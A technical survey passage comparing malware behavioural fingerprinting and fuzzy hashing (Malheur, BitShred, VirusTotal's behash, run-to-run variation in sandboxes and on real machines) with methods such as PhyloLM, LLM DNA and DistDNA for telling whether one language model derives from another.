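| Objects, operations, data flows and comparisons | 0.977 | 0.981 |

The middle row uses an earlier profile design by Bailey and colleagues. The design reached a higher recall, 0.935, with the comparison method they designed for it, which measures how well two profiles compress together, but that method cannot use banding.

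The low score for raw calls matters for language models because a model can word the same answer in many ways, much as a program can read the same file in many ways. Researchers could sort 130 Windows functions into 55 operations by hand because the functions have known purposes, but no comparable list exists for everything a language model might write.

The test was probably easier than ordinary use. It left out more than 80% of the original samples, including those on which anti-virus programs disagreed, which may well have been harder to group. Four clusters contained 86% of the remaining samples, so the results depend heavily on a few common families. Bayer and colleagues had also corrected the reference families by hand after reading reports from Anubis, the same system that recorded the behaviour for their method.

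Some clusters were artefacts of the sandbox. One contained 25 samples from ten families. All 25 had crashed, and each crash started the same Windows error-reporting tool, which the system treated as shared behaviour. Another cluster contained 179 assorted programs that Anubis could not run properly because they were written for DOS, the predecessor of Windows. An auditor of language models could make a similar mistake by grouping unrelated models that refused a probe in nearly the same words.

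### Malheur and BitShred

Malheur, described in *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2009), uses short sequences of calls as features, which keeps some information about their order. A sandbox records each call as a short code, such as "03 05" for "move a file". Further codes describe the arguments, from stable details such as folders to changeable ones such as process numbers. An analyst can choose a level of detail and ignore the codes after it.

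Malheur then collects every run of *q* consecutive calls, known as a q-gram. If a program's calls are open, read, open, read, and *q* is 2, its q-grams are "open, read" and "read, open". Malheur represents each program as a long vector with one entry for every possible q-gram, which is 1 if the program produced that q-gram and 0 if not. It scales every vector to length 1, so that long traces do not dominate, and measures the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 for two programs with the same q-grams and √2, or about 1.41, for two with none in common. If each has four q-grams and they share two, the distance is 1.

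To save time, Malheur picks a small number of typical traces, called prototypes. It starts with one trace and repeatedly adds the trace farthest from the prototypes chosen so far, until every trace is close to a prototype. In one test, 2.9% of the traces were enough. An analyst can read a prototype, unlike a list of MinHash entries, because it is a real trace.

Rieck and colleagues tested Malheur on 3,133 samples they had chosen from 24 families. They used the F-measure, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Malheur scored 0.950 using only the names of the calls and 0.936 when it also used some of their arguments, so the extra detail did not help. Bayer and colleagues' method scored 0.881 on the same samples, but its sandbox runs took place six weeks later, when the programs may have behaved differently. Their method did better on samples they had chosen themselves,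 where the precision and recall they reported give an F-measure of about 0.956.

BitShred, a 2011 system from Carnegie Mellon University, records a program's features in a single row of bits of fixed length. The row is much like one of sdhash's Bloom filters, except that each feature sets only one bit. To compare two programs, BitShred divides the number of bits set in both rows by the number set in at least one. This estimates the Jaccard similarity and is very fast to compute. Two features sometimes set the same bit, so the row has to be long enough to keep this rare. The same method works for features from a program's code or from its behaviour.

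### VirusTotal's behaviour hash

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, runs submitted files in several sandboxes and includes a behaviour hash, or "behash", in its reports. VirusTotal's *Files Behaviour* describes it only as a string "used to find similar behaviour analyses". Google Threat Intelligence's *File search modifiers* lists it as a search term, so an analyst can use one file's behash to look for other files.

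VirusTotal's *Why is similarity so relevant when investigating attacks* (2020) gives an example of such a search. Starting from one suspicious file, the company looked for similar files in several ways:

| Basis of the search | Other files found |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in the JujuBox sandbox | 11 |
| VirusTotal's own structural hash | 57 |
| Icon | 3,390 |
| Traces left by the tools that built the program | about 1.16 million |
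| List of imported functions (IMPHash) | 0 |

These are leads for an investigator, and the company did not establish which of the files shared an author. It recommended using behavioural similarity when the files differ but the attackers use the same techniques.

The example values in the documentation have 32 hexadecimal characters, the length of a 128-bit hash such as MD5. If a behash is an ordinary hash of a simplified behaviour report, two files will match only when their simplified reports are identical. It would then tolerate small differences only where the simplification removes them, as with IMPHash, and would give no score for how similar two non-matching files are.

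A behash also describes a particular run, since VirusTotal stores a separate report for each file in each sandbox. One sample report in its documentation comes from a program that stopped with an error because it could not find a data file. That report's behash summarises a failed run and may reveal little about what the program does when it works.

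## How stable are behavioural digests of malware?

A behavioural digest summarises one run of a program, and a later run of the same file may give a different digest. The program may run on another version of Windows, lose contact with the server that sends it instructions, or detect a sandbox and do nothing. Runs of a modified copy are unlikely to match the original more closely than the original's own runs match each other, so analysts need to know how much those runs vary.

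### Why one file leaves different traces

Some programs behave differently depending on the machine's settings. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues) gives the example of Ramnit, a worm that exploits a flaw in some versions of Windows 7 to gain administrator rights. The exploit creates many mutexes, markers that programs use to coordinate access to shared resources. If Ramnit already has administrator rights, or is running on another version of Windows, it skips the exploit. An analyst who studied it only in a Windows 7 sandbox might write a signature based on mutexes that are absent from many infected machines.

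The other software on the machine can also affect how malware behaves. Blackmoon, which steals banking details, tries to inject its code into particular programs and quits if none of them is running. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Blackmoon quit in its sandbox because none of those programs was there.

Programs that rely on a remote server may behave differently from one week to the next. One version of the program kuaizip stopped downloading other software around the second week of April 2018 but continued its other actions. Its server may have gone offline, or its operators may have changed its instructions. Avllazagaj and colleagues could not check, because their data did not include network activity.

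Malware may also do little because it has detected a sandbox. A computer in daily use accumulates browser history, documents and event logs, whereas a sandbox often starts from a fresh copy of Windows. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) cites a method that used such traces to tell real machines from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy. Some malware performs dummy actions when it detects a sandbox. *Duping the machine* (2015) warns that researchers have published descriptions of these actions without realising they were fake.

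Running malware in a sandbox for more than two minutes usually reveals little more of its code. Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 programs, most of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each, and excluded those that did very little. More than half of the remaining malware finished within a minute. The first two minutes covered 98% of the code that ran at all, and only 2% to 3% of the malware slept long enough to outlast a typical sandbox run. But even in 15 minutes, programs executed only about a fifth of their code on average. Network activity takes longer to appear. In an earlier experiment that Küchler and colleagues cite, with runs of up to an hour, the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the addresses that the programs contacted.

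### Variation on real computers

To measure variation outside sandboxes, Avllazagaj and colleagues used an anti-virus company's records of 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million Windows computers in 2018. The computers' owners had started the programs themselves, and the anti-virus software had not yet classified them as malicious or benign. A year later, the researchers used VirusTotal's scan results to sort the programs into malware, benign software and potentially unwanted programs, such as adware. They kept only programs that had run on at least ten computers.

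Each trace lists actions, such as creating a file, and their parameters, such as the file's name. The researchers first counted the actions in each run and compared runs of the same program on different machines within a week. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, which is the gap between the counts a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. A few odd runs have little effect on this measure. For example, a Windows piracy tool called AutoPico created four files in 52 of its 62 runs, two files in six runs and between 17 and 20 in the other four. Its interquartile range is 0, but its standard deviation is 3.67, mostly because of those last four runs.

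| | Malware | Potentially unwanted programs | Benign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 2,424 | 1,621 | 22,443 |
| Median spread in total actions | 59 | 19 | 8 |
| Median spread in files created | 34 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

An average run contained about 150 actions, so a spread of 59 is large. An appendix gives 39 instead, but malware is still by far the most variable group.

The parameters varied even more. The researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity of the values that a program used on different machines, counting a value as shared only if it appeared in every run. For all three groups, the typical result was 0 for every kind of parameter except file extensions. This test is strict, because one failed run can remove every shared value. The researchers also did not strip out details specific to each computer, so a file path that includes the user's name, for instance, will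 differ on almost every machine.

Comparing runs on the same machine a week apart removes most of those details. Benign programs then reused most of their values, with a median similarity of 0.8 or more for most kinds of parameter, while the median for malware was 0.3 at best. Some of this difference may arise because some malware does not need to recreate files it left behind on the first run, but new actions also appeared in later weeks.

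Avllazagaj and colleagues then tested whether this variation would cause clustering errors. They took four traces of each malware sample, recorded on different machines in the same week, and grouped all 9,696 traces with the compression-based method of Bailey and colleagues. A reliable method should put all four traces of a sample in the same cluster. This method did so for 67% of the samples, but split 27% across two clusters, 5% across three and 1% across four. Experiments usually use only one trace per sample, so they could not have revealed this problem.

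The figure of one third may be too high for malware in general. The anti-virus company collected traces only from programs that its other checks had failed to classify, and these may be unusually variable. Replacing random file names with placeholders, as Bayer and colleagues do, might also have grouped more of the traces together.

Variation affects trained detectors too. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) measured how much detectors' scores for the same program varied between computers. The average spread was 9.9% for malware and 5.6% for benign software, enough for a detector to classify some runs of a malicious program as benign. Detectors trained on sandbox traces were more sensitive to this variation than those trained on traces from real machines.

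### How many runs are enough?

A signature can still work if it relies on behaviour that stays the same across machines. One sample of the Glupteba malware used completely different file names from machine to machine, but it created a mutex called h48yorbq6rm87zot on every machine. Two of its other mutexes appeared on only half the machines. An analyst with a single trace could not tell which of the three mutex names to use.

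Avllazagaj and colleagues tested how many traces an analyst needs. They split file names, folder paths and commands into smaller parts, discarded any part that also appeared in benign software, and checked how many of a program's other runs the remaining parts matched. Parts of file names from one machine matched 82% of the other runs on average, and parts of folder paths matched 77%. Adding machines stopped improving the results after about three for file names, four for commands and seven for folder paths. Running the program again after three weeks also helped, but less than running it on another machine.

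These figures are for identical copies of a file. A modified version would add further differences, so it would probably be harder to recognise.

Commercial sandboxes often run a sample only once, for a few minutes at most. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to VirusTotal and other online services, and it reported back from 32 sandboxes over the next month. Of these, 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. In *Inside commercial malware sandboxes*, albocoder (2021), lead author on the study of real computers, describes a sample that sandboxes ran ten times on the day of submission, once the next day, and five more times one to two months later. He cautions that this may not be typical.

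### Unrelated programs that look alike

A digest can also match programs with no shared ancestry because they serve the same purpose. *Family Ties*, by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, points out that downloaders from different families are easily confused because they all do much the same thing, fetching a file and running it.

Shared tools are another cause. Many malware authors wrap their programs in commercial packers, installers or self-extracting archives, or use tools that turn a script into an executable. Vitale and colleagues clustered 79,993 labelled malware samples by 11 features of their files, including ssdeep and TLSH. Nine of the ten largest ssdeep clusters contained more than one family. In six of those nine, all the samples in the cluster came from the same tool. One cluster held 173 samples from 19 families, all written in the scripting language AutoIt. In two of the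 others, the labels were wrong and the families were really the same.

Most ssdeep clusters were still accurate, with an overall precision of 0.967. The errors were concentrated in the largest clusters, which an analyst is most likely to notice.

Vitale and colleagues studied files, but their finding probably applies to behavioural digests too. An installer creates folders and sets registry keys whatever program it contains. If the sandbox stops before the installed program does anything distinctive, the trace will consist mostly of the installer's actions.

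### Were the test sets too easy?

Bayer and colleagues measured their system's accuracy only on samples that most anti-virus programs assigned to the same family. *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2010) suggested that such samples might be easy to group.

They tested this with three plagiarism detectors, which look for copied software by comparing the calls that programs make. Nobody had designed these tools to cope with the disguises that malware uses, so good results would suggest that the samples were easy. Li and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,114 new samples that four anti-virus programs had all assigned to the same families. The table shows the F-measure, which combines precision and recall:

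| Method | Original samples | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer and colleagues' system | 0.956 | 0.630 |
| Plagiarism detector using whole sequences of API calls | 0.943 | 0.609 |
| Plagiarism detector using runs of three API calls | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| Plagiarism detector using runs of three system calls | 0.960 | not tested |

On the original samples, the plagiarism detectors did about as well as the specialised system, which fits the suspicion. But every method did badly on the new samples, even though scanners agreed on those too, so agreement alone is not enough to make samples easy. Li and colleagues considered the question unresolved.

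They had firmer evidence about the sizes of the families. Two families made up 75.5% of the original samples, whereas the largest family in the new set made up only 14%. Large families make a high score easier to get by chance. Suppose there are eight samples, seven from one family and one from another. Any division into groups of seven and one has a precision of at least 7/8, even if it picks out the wrong sample. If each family has four members instead, 36 of the 70 ways of choosing the first of two groups of four give the lowest possible precision, 4/8.

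When Li and colleagues cut the two largest families in the original set to 200 samples each, the F-measure of Bayer and colleagues' system fell from 0.956 to 0.815. That is still well above 0.630, so family size explains only part of the gap. Variation within families may explain some of the rest. In traces from the same sandbox, the standard deviation of the number of calls within a family averaged 6.9% of the mean for the original samples and 130.5% for the new ones.

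Li and colleagues said they did not intend this as a criticism of Bayer and colleagues, who had helped by running the new samples through their own system. The problem remained in 2025, when Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá found in *Clustering Malware at Scale* that cluster quality differed significantly between two public collections and a private one. A similarity method's accuracy on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

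### Treating a match as a lead

Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend running each sample on at least three differently configured virtual machines, or up to seven for better coverage, and again about three weeks later. Repeated runs produce better signatures and show how similar a program's behaviour is from one run to the next. If two runs of the same file typically have a similarity of 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 will miss many exact copies. An owner looking for a stolen language model likewise needs to compare the source model with itself under different settings before comparing it with a suspect.

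Abstraction removes incidental differences such as random file names, but too much makes unrelated programs look the same. For example, "downloads a file and runs it" describes every downloader. Analysts can check for this by comparing samples known to be unrelated, including some that share a packer, an installer or a purpose.

These comparison samples need several runs too. Avllazagaj and colleagues rebuilt AccessMiner, a system that learns how benign programs normally behave and flags anything else. When they trained it on one run of each benign program, it flagged most other benign runs as abnormal. Adding more runs helped, and they concluded that the training data should include obscure programs as well as popular ones.

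Malware authors who know how a digest works can also change their programs' behaviour to avoid a match. For these reasons, analysts generally use similarity to decide what to examine next. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues, 2025) describes fingerprinting as a first step that narrows down the files for further investigation. Vitale and colleagues consider false matches worse than missed ones, because a missed match mostly means more work for an analyst, while a false one can lead to wrong conclusions about who made a program.

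A malware analyst can check a match by unpacking both files and comparing their code, but a model's owner who can only query the suspect model through an API has no equivalent check.

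## How can a language model's answers become a digest?

A language model's API returns ordinary text, and two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word. To compare models by their answers, a researcher has to decide which features of the text to keep, as the designers of fuzzy hashes did for files. The process resembles the one for behaviour traces:

1. Choose the probes.
2. Collect one or more answers to each probe.
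3. Turn each answer into features, such as its first few characters or a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Combine the features, keeping track of which probe each answer belongs to.
5. Compress the result.
6. Compare it with the digest of another model.

The best probes are ones on which models partly agree. Almost any model will add "you" to "May the force be with", so this probe cannot distinguish between models. A probe that every model completes differently is no better, because it makes all models look equally unrelated.

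### PhyloLM: how a text continues

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics. Geneticists can compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, the opening of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant.

The openings come from a collection of mathematical web pages and a set of programming problems. Yax and colleagues picked lines at random and cut each one off somewhere between its 20th and 100th character. They then asked each model for the next token 32 times per opening. With 128 openings, this takes 4,096 short queries per model.

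Language models use programs called tokenizers to divide text into tokens. If two models have different tokenizers, one might produce "Biden" as a single token and the other as "Bi" followed by "den". For such pairs, PhyloLM compares the first four characters of the continuation instead of the tokens, so both models' answers are recorded as "Bide".

The digest is a table of how often the model chose each continuation. If *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the share of the time that model 1 follows opening *g* with continuation *a*, the similarity of two models is:

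*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²)

Each sum runs over all openings and continuations. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the distance between the models is −log *S*.

In an invented example, three models complete the opening "The train arrives at". Model A says "noon" 80% of the time and "nine" 20%. Model B says "noon" 60% of the time and "nine" 40%. Their similarity is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.94, and their distance is 0.06. Model C says "noon" 10% of the time and "dawn" 90%. Its similarity to A is 0.11, and their distance is 2.2.

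Each model must be sampled repeatedly, because with one answer from each, A and B would look identical 56% of the time and completely different otherwise. Yax and colleagues found that adding openings made the results more consistent, but that too few samples per opening made every pair of models look unrelated.

They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones and drew family trees from the distances. For five fine-tuned models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented history, although the programming probes put its root in the wrong place. In the full collection, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, but the OPT and Pythia families and a small Falcon model were mixed together. Different organisations developed these mixed models, but all trained them on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Shared training data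 may therefore have reduced the distances between independently trained models, which is one way a behavioural digest could fail as evidence of theft.

Most chat services also add hidden text, such as markers showing where the user's message begins, so the model never receives the opening on its own. Only 14 of the 45 closed models continued a text exactly as supplied, and Yax and colleagues analysed the others separately.

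Other researchers have tried different features of the next token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of single-token answers. Among 163 models, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) records which tokens have the highest probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. On 26 models, it recognised models from the same group with an AUC of 0.942, against 0.765 for a measure based on the probabilities, which suggests that discarding detail can improve a digest, as it can with malware traces.

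### LLM DNA: what the answers mean

The opening characters of an answer reveal little about the rest of it, so *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a digest from whole answers. Each model answers 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public test sets covering reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge.

A sentence-embedding model then converts each answer to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so replacing "holiday" with "vacation" should make little difference. The default embedding model can produce 4,096 numbers per answer. Joining the lists for all 600 answers in a fixed order gives about 2.46 million numbers, and each position always corresponds to the same prompt.

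Random projection reduces these 2.46 million numbers to 128. To get the first of the 128, the program multiplies each of the 2.46 million by its own random weight and adds up the results. It repeats this with fresh weights for each of the other 127. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The program uses the same weights for every model, so adding a new model leaves the existing digests unchanged.

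Random weights approximately preserve the distances between models. Each weighted sum gives a noisy estimate of how far apart two models are, and much of the noise cancels out over 128 sums. For a typical pair, the distance between the two digests is off by about 6%. Wu and colleagues found that a digest of four numbers was too short to detect relationships well, and that results stopped improving at around 128 numbers.

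### What the mathematics guarantees

Wu and colleagues define a model's DNA as any short list of numbers that satisfies a bi-Lipschitz condition. Let *d*_H be the distance between two models' behaviour, averaged over all possible inputs, and let *d*_τ be the distance between their digests. There must be two positive constants, *c*₁ and *c*₂, such that for every pair of models:

*c*₁ × *d*_H ≤ *d*_τ ≤ *c*₂ × *d*_H

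With constants of 0.9 and 1.1, for example, two models whose behaviour is 10 units apart would have digests between 9 and 11 units apart. A digest with such bounds could not behave like ssdeep, which can give a score of 0 to two files that differ by nine well-placed bytes.

The condition's upper limit means that a small change in behaviour produces a small change in the digest. Two digests will be within 0.5 of each other if the models' behaviour differs by no more than 0.5/*c*₂. The lower limit means that models with similar digests must behave similarly. Wu and colleagues call these two properties inheritance and genetic determinism.

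The proof that such digests exist uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result that lets us project a finite set of points into fewer dimensions while keeping all the distances between them nearly the same. The number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, and a random projection works with high probability.

Inheritance and genetic determinism both concern a model's behaviour, not its weights. Inheritance applies to a fine-tuned model only if its behaviour has stayed close to the original's. Wu and colleagues define "evolution" as any change, including distillation, that moves a model's behaviour by less than a set amount. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real thief's fine-tuning moves it. Genetic determinism helps an accuser even less, because it also applies to independently trained models. If two of them happen to behave alike, their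 digests must by definition be close.

The proof also concerns an idealised digest, which compares the scores each model assigns to every possible output for every possible input. The working version uses embeddings of sampled answers to 600 prompts. Wu and colleagues show that an average over randomly chosen prompts approaches the average over all prompts as the number of prompts grows, but that result does not account for whatever the embedding model fails to capture.

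### The test on 305 models

To test the digests, Wu and colleagues collected 305 models of 100 million to 70 billion weights from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's records of which models derive from which. They drew another 83 pairs at random and treated those as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random splits.

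They also ran a harder version limited to models with the same tokenizer, which tend to behave more alike. The table gives the AUC for both:

| Method | All models | Models with the same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that models from one organisation are related | 0.606 | 0.500 |
| PhyloLM | 0.788 | 0.760 |
| LLM DNA, default embedding model | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| LLM DNA, MPNet embedding model | 0.990 | 0.960 |
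| LLM DNA, BGE embedding model | 0.992 | 0.944 |

The choice of embedding model made little difference, even though the default has 8 billion weights and MPNet has only 0.1 billion. The prompts didn't need to make sense either, since the default version reached 0.987 with 600 prompts of random English words. An owner could therefore produce new probes easily, although Wu and colleagues warn that some APIs may reject such prompts.

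Most of the unrelated pairs behind the impressive AUC of 0.992 were easy to tell apart, because two models drawn at random from such a varied collection usually differ in developer, size and training data. Owners will struggle more with independently trained models that resemble the source, and the drop in the right-hand column suggests how much harder those are.

The test was also small. Each split left about 33 pairs for testing, about half of them unrelated, so a single false positive changed the false positive rate by about six percentage points. With the BGE embedding model, the average precision and recall imply that the classifier labelled about one in ten unrelated pairs as related.

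Wu and colleagues argue that many of these apparent errors reflect undocumented relationships between models. Of the 15 examples they list, nine pair two of Alibaba's Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The models in each pair differ in size, and ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of weights, so neither can be a fine-tuned copy of the other. For an owner trying to prove theft, such a match would be a false alarm. Other examples are harder to explain by a shared origin. One pairs a small coding model based on Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 3, and another pairs the same coding model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

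### How fine-tuning moved the digest

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues retrained all the weights of Llama3-8B-Instruct on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mathematics problems published after the model's release. The digest moved by 0.69 after training on only 10 problems and by 0.80 after training on 10,000.

They conclude that the digest changes sharply at first and then slowly, and that its overall pattern remains stable. But the sharp initial change may be due to chance, because the models chose their words partly at random and two runs of the unmodified model would also have produced different digests. The experiment compared each fine-tuned model with the original, but did not compare two runs of the original. If two such runs were already about 0.7 apart, then fine-tuning on 10 examples had no measurable effect and even 10,000 had only a modest one. That would help an owner recognise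 a fine-tuned copy, but these figures cannot show whether it is the case. An owner would also need to know how far unrelated models are from the original on the same scale.

### How close this is to a fuzzy hash

These methods have much in common with TLSH:

| | TLSH | PhyloLM | LLM DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The bytes of a file | 4,096 short continuations | 600 answers |
| Features | Triplets of nearby bytes | Next token or first four characters | Meaning, as a list of numbers |
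| Digest | 128 buckets, two bits each, plus a header | Frequencies for each opening | 128 numbers |
| Comparison | Sum of differences | Overlap of frequencies | Straight-line distance |
| Same digest on a second attempt? | Yes | Only approximately | Only approximately |

Nilsimsa, an older text digest, is simpler still. It sorts three-character sequences into 256 buckets and records one bit for each bucket, showing whether its count is above average. Its designers wanted to catch near-identical spam messages, and *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) uses it to find malware traffic hidden in requests for internet addresses.

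Keeping only the sign of each projection could turn LLM DNA into a string of bits in much the same way. This technique is called SimHash, and *SimKey* (2025), a paper on watermarking, credits it to a 2002 paper by Moses Charikar. To produce each bit, SimHash multiplies each number in a list by a random weight and adds up the results. It records 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. With weights (1, −1), for example, the list (2, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the bit is 1, while (1, 2) gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the bit is 0.

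Each list of numbers also defines an arrow, and each set of random weights defines a flat boundary through the arrows' starting point. Two arrows get different bits when the boundary passes between them, which happens with probability θ/180 if the angle between them is θ degrees. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026), another watermarking paper, uses this result for sentence embeddings. With *m* independent boundaries, the number of differing bits, known as the Hamming distance, follows a binomial distribution with mean *m* × θ/180.

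Here is how this would work with 256 bits. The angles are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real models:

| Angle between two models | Chance that a bit differs | Average number of differing bits | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 in 6 | 43 | 6 |
| 80° | 4 in 9 | 114 | 8 |
| 90° | 1 in 2 | 128 | 8 |

If derivatives were 30 degrees from the source and unrelated models 80 degrees, a threshold of about 75 differing bits would almost always separate them. With only 16 bits, the two groups would average about 3 and 7 differing bits, and random variation would often make them overlap. In practice, even unrelated models may be fairly close together, because models answering the same question usually write about the same subject.

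A 256-bit digest takes up 32 bytes, the same as a SHA-256 hash. An owner could search a large collection of these digests by splitting each one into bands, as with MinHash. But SimHash discards the lengths of the arrows, and it can't recover information the embedding has lost, whichever boundaries are chosen.

Nobody appears to have published a SimHash digest of a language model's API answers as a way to test whether one model descends from another. The closest published design, from *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), needs the model's weights. It takes the average difference between a model's internal states when reading harmful and harmless requests, called a "refusal vector", and reduces it to a SimHash.

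The similarity score is based on the share of bits that differ between two hashes. It is 1 for identical hashes and about 0 for unrelated ones. Quantised copies scored 0.82 to 0.88 on average against their source models, and merged models 0.50 to 0.61. Independently trained models scored between −0.17 and 0.13. In a separate test, the hash matched all 76 derivatives to the correct family out of six.

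The paper describes a 512-bit hash, but every score it reports for the unrelated pairs is a multiple of 1/64, which is what a 128-bit hash would produce. A shorter hash would also explain why those scores vary so much even though the underlying refusal vectors were almost exactly at right angles. Xu and Sheng propose ways for outsiders to verify such a hash without seeing the weights, but have not built them.

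Researchers have also used binary digests for other models. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes earlier hashes of the weights of image-recognition networks, and *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) continues that work. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) instead obtains a string of bits from a language model's outputs. Each bit records which of two chosen tokens the model is more likely to output in response to a specially constructed prompt, so the method uses no random projection.

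### Why the same model gives different digests

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how random the choice is. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of *p*. An auditor may not know either setting.

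Sampling noise affects even very simple digests. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their favourite one-word answers. The favourites matched on 84% of questions between two halves of one day's answers, and on 89% between larger samples taken weeks or months apart. Having fewer samples therefore caused more disagreement than the passage of time.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, measured the effect on digests like LLM DNA. They gave 41 checkpoints (saved versions of models) 100 probes made of random Chinese text, and repeated this 32 times at each of nine combinations of settings. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each model's 32 digests at each combination. To compare two distributions, they used the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

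| Comparison | Average distance, 32 runs | Average distance, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Two checkpoints from the same family | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| Same checkpoint, temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Two checkpoints from different families | 0.988 | 0.976 |

So lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's digests at least as much as switching to another model in its family. Lowering it to 0.7 changed them about as much as switching to a model from a different family. The top-p changes that Hu and colleagues tried had smaller effects.

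The distances are too high. When Hu and colleagues compared two sets of 32 runs from the same checkpoint at the same settings, they got a distance of 0.728 rather than one close to 0. A distribution of 128 numbers is hard to estimate from 32 examples, and every distance in the table fell when they used 64. The pattern held, but on a second measure, lowering the temperature to 0.7 had a somewhat smaller effect than changing families.

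### DistDNA: comparing repeated answers

Hu and colleagues' own method, DistDNA, asks each of 20 probes four times and compares the resulting sets of answers. For any two answers with embeddings *z* and *w*, it calculates a similarity:

*k*(*z*, *w*) = exp(−‖*z* − *w*‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, set beforehand on separate probes, determines how quickly it falls. For each probe, the squared distance between models *q* and *r* is:

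*d*² = (average similarity within *q*'s answers) + (average similarity within *r*'s answers) − 2 × (average similarity between *q*'s answers and *r*'s)

DistDNA averages this over the probes. Suppose the three averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The distance would be 0 if the answers of *q* and *r* were as similar to each other as they were among themselves. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy. Unlike a comparison of average embeddings, it can distinguish two models whose answers are similar on average but vary in different ways.

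A small number of answers makes the distance look larger than it is. Let *V* measure how much a model's answers to the same probe vary, averaged over the probes, and let *R* be the number of answers per probe. Hu and colleagues prove that:

expected measured *d*² = true *d*² + *V*_q/*R*_q + *V*_r/*R*_r

If *V* is 0.4 for both models, four answers per probe add 0.2 to the squared distance, even when the models are identical, and sixteen add 0.05. This error can also distort rankings, because a reference model with more varied answers appears farther away than it should. Hu and colleagues tried subtracting an estimate of the error, with mixed results.

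To test identification, they stored eight reference digests, collected at different settings, for each of 115 checkpoints. They then collected new answers at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p and matched each resulting digest to the nearest reference. DistDNA's accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 73.7% for an adapted version of LLM DNA, 61.3% for an adapted PhyloLM and 0.9% for guessing. Training a classifier on the reference digests raised DistDNA's accuracy to 89.9%.

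Most of the improvement over LLM DNA came from keeping more information about the average answers. A simpler version of DistDNA that compared only average embeddings reached 80.4%. In a further test with newly collected answers and unchanged references, it scored 76.7%, against 72.1% for the full version.

In an experiment with 30 checkpoints and a trained classifier, repeating a few questions gave higher accuracy than using the same number of queries to ask different questions. Accuracy was 92.4% with 80 questions asked once each and 99.8% with five questions asked 16 times each.

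### Identifying a known model is not detecting a derivative

In the main DistDNA test, the model to be identified was always one of the 115 enrolled checkpoints. An owner investigating a theft usually faces a model that nobody has enrolled, because the thief has modified it. The nearest enrolled checkpoint will then be a different model, though it may be an ancestor of the stolen one.

A method that is good at identifying individual models can be worse at helping an owner find stolen copies. The 115 checkpoints included both original models and fine-tuned versions of them, such as SmolLM2-135M and its instruction-following version. To score well, a method had to tell these apart, but a test for stolen copies has to match a model to its original despite such differences.

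A method that picks the nearest reference returns an answer even when the reference collection contains no relative of the model being tested. Hu and colleagues tested this by leaving some models out of the collection. A distance threshold intended to accept 95% of digests from known models also accepted 83.5% of digests from the omitted models. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. A stricter filter reduced it to 18.3%, but also rejected 15.5% of digests from known models.

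*Forty Questions* reports that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest neighbours among the models tested. The company Writer sells Palmyra under its own name and has not said which model, if any, Palmyra was built from. The paper concludes that the two models answer alike, which does not prove that one derives from the other. Writer's service also appears to add text to users' questions, which may have affected the answers.

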